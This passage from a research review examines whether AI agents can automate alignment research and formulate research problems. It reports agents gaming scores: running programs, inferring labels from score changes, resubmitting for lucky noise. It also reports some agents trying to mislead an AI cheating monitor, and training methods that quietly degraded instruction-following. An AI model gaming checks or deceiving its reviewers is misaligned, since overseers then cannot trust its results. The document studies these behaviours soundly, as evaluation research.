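Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "method" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. The PGR is negative if the strong model reaches only 55%, because it is then less accurate than the weak model.

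Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They chose these models because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and one training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the model compares two chatbot replies and predicts which is better. In two other tasks, it judges whether a maths answer or a piece of code is correct.

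Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which had the code for the four methods and could read each other's findings on a shared forum. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a server, which returned only the PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours, the agents' best method reached 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

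Many of the ideas were fairly simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, compares the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. When examples with similar representations share a weak label, that label is more likely to be right, so the method favours those examples and discards half of the training set. Another method, which reached 0.93, adjusts the strong model until its choice between two replies is confident and doesn't depend on which reply comes first, which requires no correct labels. The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

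The agents had advantages over the two researchers that the scores don't reflect. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the researchers' code. The agents also worked for 800 hours, which is more than two people can work in a week. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

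Results on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports how the agents' two best methods scored when applied to maths and coding. The researchers could adjust numerical settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on maths, so overfitting to the chat data can't explain most of the gain. On coding it scored 0.47, still about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and made the model worse than its teacher on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses were much poorer for code.

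A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the one that scored 0.97. They also used the crudest way of asking the model for its preference, a single choice between A and B, and suspect that this is why the gain was so small. One failed trial isn't much evidence against the agents' methods, but nobody has yet shown that the result carries over to a production model.

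### Ten failures and several tests for each

Wen and colleagues recommended that agents work on several datasets at once, so that they have less reason to exploit the peculiarities of one. The later experiment by Chen and colleagues was built around this precaution. For each of the ten alignment failures, they chose three to five public benchmarks for the agents to hill-climb and kept another as a held-out test. On each benchmark b they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

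closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the score of the model before the agent trains it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of each gap they closed, which heavily penalises a method that makes little progress on one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

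Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had roughly 30 minutes on one processor. The rules prohibited the agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

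| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
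| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

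The top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which another AI invents new scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods made the model safer on almost every failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audits are the better test, because the researchers had used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to audit.

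In an early trial with a more capable model, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent around 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success, so this result is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

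Before any agent started, people had to decide which benchmarks to trust. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses and checked that:

- the answer key was correct
- the benchmark differed from the others for the same failure, for instance in its subject or its way of scoring
- a bad score reflected the failure itself, and not a model that had misunderstood the test
- the test could finish in about half an hour.

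The researchers also had to decide what counted as the same failure. MASK, the honesty benchmark, tests whether a model lies under pressure. They considered lying on instruction a different problem, so they excluded it from the held-out test. When they report that a method generalises, they mean it works on new cases of the failure they defined.

### What happened with only one benchmark

To find out whether the choice of tests mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents had found something specific to one benchmark. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the usual held-out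 test, in which a model uses software tools.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gives clearer support. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. The agents had done the task as stated, but when Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three unseen benchmarks, its average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

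A model can score well on a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues added a check for this, without which an agent would have had good reason to submit a useless model. On one benchmark, methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

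Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for deception and prompt injection. For deception, where lower audit scores are better, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking, and the agents' later progress added very little. With so few methods audited, this may be partly chance. In another run, agents could train only methods that a language model judged to be novel. That run's winner on sycophancy scored higher on the benchmarks than the winner of an ordinary run, but did worse in the audit.

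### How much did human ideas help?

Once a task and its tests exist, people can still suggest how to solve it. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents given different starting directions with nine given none. The directions were deliberately vague, such as using tools for looking inside a model or giving some training examples more weight. The agents without directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially training the model on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but the agents with directions improved faster and finished higher.

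More detailed guidance made the results worse in development runs. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. Many sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents wasted time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt the results, because agents ran full experiments before they had run a small test of the main assumption. Wen and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons at full scale. Because Claude wrote the detailed ideas, the comparison also doesn't show that an expert's detailed ideas would have been harmful.

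Chen and colleagues collected and tested 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. For three failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

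This doesn't show that agents have better ideas than experts, because the researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents could test about 150 methods for each failure and keep the best. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The best human and agent methods for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave in a neutral setting, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, which were meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything the user says.

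In a fairer test of the ideas, 30 new runs each started from one of the human proposals, and 30 others let the agents choose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas. Those agents explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and they did no better in the end.

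So an expert's proposal had no measurable benefit for the agents. But they already had a survey of the published research, which is full of human ideas. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. The vague directions in the earlier experiment may have helped because those agents had no such survey, or because Opus 4.6 was a weaker model than Opus 4.8. Nobody has run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

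### High scores that missed the purpose

Wen and colleagues put what they call substantial effort into making their tasks hard to exploit. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. The agents found other ways to raise the score, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.
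- On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- The researchers had collected programs from many language models so that writing style wouldn't give away the answer. Agents sorted the programs by their likely author and worked out which authors were more reliable.
- Some agents repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Others inferred correct labels from small changes in the score that the server returned.

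When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. In the end, the researchers let the agents optimize their scores only on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and held back maths and coding to test whether the methods carried over. They also disqualified the exploits they found.

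These cases show how reward hacking can reveal a flaw in the task statement. The score measured only how well the agents predicted which programs were correct, and running a program is an excellent way to find out. Doing so defeated the purpose only because the researchers wanted to know how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher when nobody can check the answer, and the score didn't include that condition. A held-out test can't reveal a flaw that it shares with the original task. The maths and coding exploits worked even on the separate, harder test questions because those questions had the same loophole.

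Chen and colleagues closed several of these loopholes in advance. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. An AI monitor read the code before each training run, and a later review for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise the score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a prohibited step. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

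The task statement was only partly to blame. The resubmissions exploited a weakness, since a single noisy measurement decided a method's rank. But the rules clearly prohibited using benchmark data, and an agent that disguised a prohibited step was breaking a rule it had understood, so better wording wouldn't have prevented that. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots, although Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

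Some of the damage did not involve cheating. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check passed these methods because it was too imprecise to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents were trying to raise the safety scores, and the task statement allowed them to do so in ways that made models worse at following instructions. Nothing suggests that they aimed for drops too small to detect.

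### Research questions without a score

Both experiments gave agents a number to raise. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

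One question, which bears directly on alignment, was whether researchers can break a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) into separate traits, and measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, evidence about whether the traits were independent, and at least one test of a behaviour it hadn't trained for. The question didn't specify any traits, dataset or measure. The other question was how to detect when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate after deployment. It was more specific, and listed the detector's inputs and required outputs and the obvious approaches that wouldn't be good enough.

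The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to fix one fault in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

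The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three candidate methods gave some positive results. It chose five traits by hand, including formal, cheerful and verbose, and measured each mainly by counting words associated with it. Because it had trained the model on text full of such words, the word counts could rise without much change in the underlying trait. The reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called the measure weak and potentially circular. He also objected to the choice of traits and to the small, poorly justified datasets.

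Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but this was a side comment that he said he wouldn't include in a real review, and it wasn't a reason for the rejection. His team wanted a space of traits that people could search when training future personas. The task statement explained why control over personas matters for safety but didn't mention that use, so the agent could hardly have known about it.

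The agent on the other question tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. He also thought the detector the agent offered instead was mostly a copy of earlier work.

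Both agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in many rounds, and its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts, so the agents had plenty of warning. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed new data or a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An agent can use PGR to see which of two methods did better, but it can't tell from a rejection what to try next.

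Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some co-authors prefer other explanations, such as a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The experiment may also have contributed, because it required a paper and an agent with no good result couldn't simply say so. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions. Repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to be the cause.

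The evidence is thin. The test had only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own views about how to answer the questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The result describes agents of mid-2026, not a permanent limit, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

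### Where the results leave claim B

The table sets out who did each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People, from their own unpublished papers |
| Measure of success | People, using PGR from earlier research | People, combining public benchmarks | People asked for a publishable paper, and agents chose what to measure |
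| Test data | People | People selected and checked existing benchmarks | Agents |
| Ideas | Agents, mostly with vague directions from people | Agents, with a human proposal in some runs | Agents |
| Running the experiments | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Checking the results | A server computed scores, and people looked for exploits and tested transfer | Programs and AI judges, following tests that people designed | AI reviewers during the work, and the original authors at the end |

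The scored experiments support the part of claim B that says the remaining work can be handed to agents much better than the part that says it is easy. Two researchers who knew the problem well recovered less than a quarter of the gap in a week, and experts' plans for three alignment failures produced no improvement. The agents needed hundreds of hours or well over a hundred attempts, and on sycophancy they still closed only about a quarter of the gap. They succeeded because each attempt was cheap and a program could score it. Chen and colleagues estimate that model use cost about $4 per hour for an agent, while they paid the human researchers $150 per hour.

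The problems were also unusually well suited to agents. Anthropic says the researchers chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't so neat. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks. These results show what agents can do with problems of this kind, but not how much of alignment research can be stated this way.

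The personas question from Kirgis and colleagues largely doesn't count against claim B, because nobody had fully formulated it. The agent had to choose the traits, the data and the measures itself. The reviewer criticised those choices most, which supports claim A if work is measured by difficulty. Incomplete formulation explains less about the result on the other question, which was more precise but received the lower score. That agent's mistakes, such as drawing a general conclusion from six failures and stopping its search too early, came after the question was clear.

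The strongest evidence that formulation matters is the jailbreak experiment with single benchmarks, because the task changed while the agents stayed much the same. The agents' methods carried over to new tests when they were given several benchmarks, but mostly didn't when they were given only one. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how well a method will generalise from a given benchmark before running the experiment. Wen and colleagues learned which of their datasets were easy to exploit only by watching agents exploit them. In both cases people had to revise or check the task in light of what the solver did, which fits weak separability better than strong separability.

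None of these studies measured what share of the research hours went into formulating the problem. Wen and colleagues report the agents' time and cost in detail, but they mention the substantial effort behind their tasks without saying how long it took. Chen and colleagues describe how people checked each benchmark, but not how long the checks took. People read at least 2,000 examples and responses if every scored and held-out benchmark was checked separately. Other researchers had also already spent time building the benchmarks they relied on. Kirgis and colleagues report that the original authors wrote the questions, but not how long that took. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, but their experiment didn't measure how much of the work it already takes.

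## Can AI agents formulate research problems themselves?

People chose the questions in all three experiments. Claim A would still hold if agents learned to choose questions too, because formulation can be most of the work no matter who does it. But having people write the task statements and agents do the rest makes sense only if people are better than agents at writing them, which is an empirical question.

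### Three levels of AI involvement

Tian and Narayanan distinguish three levels of AI involvement in formulation. They classify a result by where its decisive formulation came from, regardless of how old or difficult the problem is. The examples in the table are made up.

| Level | What people supply | What the AI system adds | Example from honesty research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-formulated (F-0) | A target so specific that only the solution is missing | Nothing to the question | People ask for the highest score on a fixed benchmark |
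| AI-refined (F-1) | A domain, a broad aim or a first question | A subproblem, conjecture or restatement that materially changes the direction of the research | People ask for a more honest model, the agent proposes studying evasive answers separately, and the project changes course |
| AI-originated (F-2) | Broad guidance about the domain | A question, with a substantive account of why it is new and important | People ask for useful work on alignment, and the agent proposes evasion as the problem and explains why |

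To reach the highest level, the AI system has to explain why the question is new and important before anyone selects it. A later explanation doesn't count, because people can find a motivation for almost any finished project. Restating a person's problem or producing a close variant doesn't count either. Showing that an AI system originated a question therefore requires a record of the first instructions and of how the final question was selected, which a finished paper rarely includes.

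Tian and Narayanan applied the scale to 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory and rated every one human-formulated. This is weaker evidence about AI systems' ability than it seems, because many of the results settle conjectures that people had published years earlier, and such results would almost certainly get that rating. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to a conjecture that was about ten years old. Tian and Narayanan also point out that researchers may be reluctant to disclose that an AI system chose their question. They present the finding as a description of their sample, not as a limit on what AI systems can do.

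### Five runs with only an area

A more direct test is to give an agent an area and let it choose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) did this with a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol. One or two sentences pointed the agent towards societal problems that it could study with open data. It then had 12 hours to choose a question, do the research on a laptop and write a paper. Nobody gave it research advice along the way.

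The agent did have a detailed procedure for finding a question:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind, and score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and look outside computer science for people who could now make a judgement they couldn't make before.
3. Write at least twelve more questions, and revise or discard any whose answer follows from definitions or can't be checked against public data.
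4. Search for earlier work on the best five, and run short trials of the best three.
5. Get a critique of the best five from a different AI model.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

Fujimura reports five consecutive runs, all of which produced a complete paper. One was a pilot that the original plan had excluded. The plan changed after three of the later results were known, which Fujimura discloses as a deviation. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including disasters, farming and cultural heritage, and took 33 to 72 minutes to choose one.

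The choices varied much less than the candidates. Four of the five studies used satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images, and two used the same US inventory of wetlands, though no run had access to another's output. Fujimura attributes the convergence partly to the model and partly to the procedure, which requires a recent technology with public outputs and a public answer key. Few resources meet all those conditions. In alignment, requiring a public answer key would probably exclude the question of whether a model is scheming, because no public dataset records which models are.

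A person still chose the research area. During development, Fujimura changed a few sentences of the instructions between runs, and the candidates changed with them.

| Area in the instructions | What the agent proposed | What it chose to study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 questions, both in mathematics | A version of the birthday problem with unequal probabilities |
| Computer science | 9 of 15 questions about computer systems | Savings from caching the results of workflows |
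| Computer science, with future AI research agents as the readers | 16 of 19 questions about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether results that support a hypothesis make AI agents check less |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems | 14 of 15 questions about society or the environment | Monitoring of a group of industrial chemicals in drinking water |

These weren't controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions also changed. In the caching run, the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing time, and 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. This suggests that an agent with little else to go on derives topics from its own limits. Fujimura later told agents not to do this.

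The five evaluation runs come close to the AI-originated level. Each agent was given only a broad area and recorded its reasons before it began the main study. But a person had refined the procedure over 13 development runs, and it specified that the question should apply a new technology to a societal problem. The agents arguably chose their questions from a family that the person had formulated.

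According to Fujimura, the system is weakest at choosing "a question whose answer matters and is not fixed by the design." In one run, the agent tested a correction on satellite measurements that needed little correction, so the lack of improvement was largely predictable. In another, much of the result followed from the mathematics of a set of 50 weather forecasts. A third compared ways of estimating changes in Swiss crops, but predicting no change beat all of them.

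Two other AI models reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they called the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human has yet evaluated the papers, and nobody has calibrated the AI reviewers against human decisions. The sample is also small and uses only one research model. The agents chose their own studies and completed them, but they had difficulty choosing questions worth the effort.

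### Ideas before and after the work

The best-known comparison between human and AI research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write ideas and others to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones, but considered them slightly less feasible.

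*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, then tested whether the ideas worked. 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores dropped more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and according to Fujimura, the AI ideas' advantage disappeared.

The models in this study are now outdated, but its results are still a reason for caution about expert judgments of research proposals. Experts can misjudge a proposal when they read it, and they seem to have misjudged AI proposals more than human ones. The study is also weaker evidence about formulation than about solutions, because the researchers set the topics and many of the ideas were new methods for a known problem.

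*Beyond Better Ideas*, a 2026 study, compared proposals from a person working with AI to proposals from two people working together. Experts gave both kinds similar overall ratings, but the two kinds addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases. An AI collaborator may therefore change which questions people ask without making them noticeably better or worse, although two pairs of people might also have chosen different questions.

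### Do agents choose what researchers choose?

Expert ratings are expensive, so newer tests compare AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in those areas in 2026. A language model judged whether a paper and a similar proposal agreed on the problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

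On ideas overall, the agents reached about 18% of the human level, which is the level at which the 2026 papers matched one another. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a community works on but fail to turn them into the same concrete approaches as the community. Their figures for papers on automated research, the area closest to this subject, support only part of that conclusion. For these figures, the agents were given only the research area.

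| Share of 2026 papers matched on each part | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By other 2026 papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| By proposals from Llama 4 Scout | 7.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| By proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Both the agents and the human papers matched more problems than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek's proposals covered about 11% of the problems and 6% of the approaches. Llama's came closer to the human level on approaches than on problems. The human papers had an advantage because there were 1,136 of them in the area and each model wrote only 300 proposals, but writing more proposals raised the scores only slightly.

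A coarser comparison by Zhong and colleagues gave a very different result. They labelled each document with a task and a method. When DeepSeek's agents received topics and could read one another's work, they covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the combinations. The agents reached the topics far more easily than the particular problems within them. This fits the distinction between a topic and a formulated problem, and suggests that agents do the early part of formulation better than the rest.

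*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports similar results from a stricter comparison, in which agents try to recover the decisions behind a particular human paper. Even the best idea for each paper met only 42% of the checklist items about the problem, 16% of those about the gap in existing research, and 12% of those about the motivation and the method. The gap and the motivation make a broad problem worth studying, and the agents rarely recovered either.

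Agreement with people is a questionable measure of taste, because a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might be better than those that people did pursue. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking 11 reviewers to score 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. The AI proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall and the human papers 49. For expected success the averages were 50 and 71, and the AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the agents had found good directions that everyone else overlooked.

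Two details weaken the result. Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against such work could have affected the scores. Llama 4 Scout matched the largest number of human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings, so a high matching score doesn't show that the ideas are good. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, and none was among the leading models of autumn 2026.

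### Judgement once the problem is fixed

Stronger models do much better than weaker ones when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two. The model under test proposes experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The paper reports the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed.

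The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the best of the two or more experts who tried each task, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The ratio among leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. These figures suggest that AI systems are capable of some scientific judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn say explicitly that they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and all eight of their tasks have a clear score.

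One variation tests part of formulation. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. The ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions.

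The two models' behavior is perhaps more informative. In almost every run, they made their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a proxy is a central part of writing a task statement, and the newer model seems to have done it better.

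Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 submissions by AI models contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Both the models and the experts combined or adapted published techniques, so this result isn't evidence of a human advantage.

### What the laboratories report

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Under OpenAI's definition, the intern works on problems formulated by humans, so reaching the goal doesn't show whether it could find good problems itself.

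In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's own scale, "leads" means that Claude does the work while people supervise it. An agent can lead a project that somebody else chose, so the 26% doesn't measure who sets the direction.

Both accounts are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and each company has commercial reasons to describe its systems as capable and its staff as in control. OpenAI's statement also describes how it organises research, and a company might keep people in charge of priorities either because agents choose badly or because it wants to remain responsible for the choice regardless of what agents can do.

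### The view that finding problems stays human

Several researchers expect the division between finding problems and solving them to last. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) draw on Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. They argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from noticing something that existing theories can't accommodate, which means finding a problem rather than solving one. They write that current AI systems are good at well-structured tasks, but that experienced researchers report the systems often fall short at finding problems.

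They rely mainly on those reports as evidence. They call their preference for keeping people involved an "instinct" and leave open whether AI systems will acquire the ability. Simon himself drew a more optimistic conclusion about machines from the same distinction.

Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, makes the stronger claim that formulating questions in social science is "irreducibly human". The argument has three steps:

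1. Choosing a good question depends on tacit knowledge, such as whether leading scholars find an approach tired or which disputes in a field are still live.
2. AI systems have access only to knowledge that someone has made explicit.
3. So an AI system can suggest questions, but a person has to judge them.

The second premise is doubtful. Developers also train models on people's preferences and on the results of the models' own actions, and either could teach a model something that nobody has written down. The first premise is more convincing, but much of the knowledge in Zhang's examples is about what a community will welcome. Researchers need that knowledge to publish papers, but it is less clear that they need it to find the right question about a new kind of AI system, which the community may be confused about.

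Zhang's examples of human originality also set a high standard. One is Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that weak social ties are often more useful than strong ones, which Zhang says nobody could have derived from the earlier literature. Very few human papers meet that standard, and Zhang grants that most published work doesn't need to. Because nearly every researcher would fall short of it, the standard can't show that people in general should keep the job of formulating research problems. Zhang calls the paper a conceptual framework, not an empirical test.

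Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) come closer to an observation in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They rated nine kinds of AI agent on seven features of human problem-solving, including deciding which problems are worth investigating. They judged that no kind of agent really did this. Systems built to automate science only appeared to, by ranking hypotheses within an objective that a person had supplied. But the ratings are their own, and are based partly on the fact that people give every such system its objective. This reflects how people use agents, not necessarily what agents can do, and the agents in Fujimura's runs had a much looser objective than most.

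Richardson and colleagues also cite evidence that when a request leaves the framing open, coding agents mostly choose one without saying so. For delegation, this matters more than originality does. Agents already formulate parts of problems whenever a task statement is incomplete, as Kirgis and colleagues' personas agent did. Someone who doesn't notice may believe that a human formulated the whole problem.

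Mohammed Abouzaid told The Star that the key step in modern mathematical research is often identifying the big motivating question (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He is well placed to judge where the creativity lies, and his view is relevant to claim A, but it doesn't establish that a machine can't take that step.

The view rests mainly on judgement, and the measurements support a narrower version of it. Agents have so far chosen questions that experts or AI reviewers rate as less promising or too predictable, and they are better at finding topics than problems. None of this shows that the limit is permanent. Ting and colleagues also worry that researchers will drift towards whatever AI makes easy to study. In Fujimura's results, the agents repeatedly chose the same public datasets, which is a small example of such a drift.

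### Evidence from alignment itself

Almost all of these results come from other fields, and the evidence from alignment is thinner. *TASTE*, by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (2026), tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Zhong and colleagues report that the models trailed human experts at comparing proposals. This kind of test is the most relevant because an agent that can't recognise a good proposal is unlikely to select one reliably. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE* scores models on whether they agree with experts, not on how the research turned out. Since experts in the field disagree about what to ask, a model could score poorly even when its judgement is correct.

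The experiments with alignment agents give only indirect evidence. Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested how human ideas affected their agents, but only after people had defined the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks include defending models against adversarial prompts, again with a score supplied.

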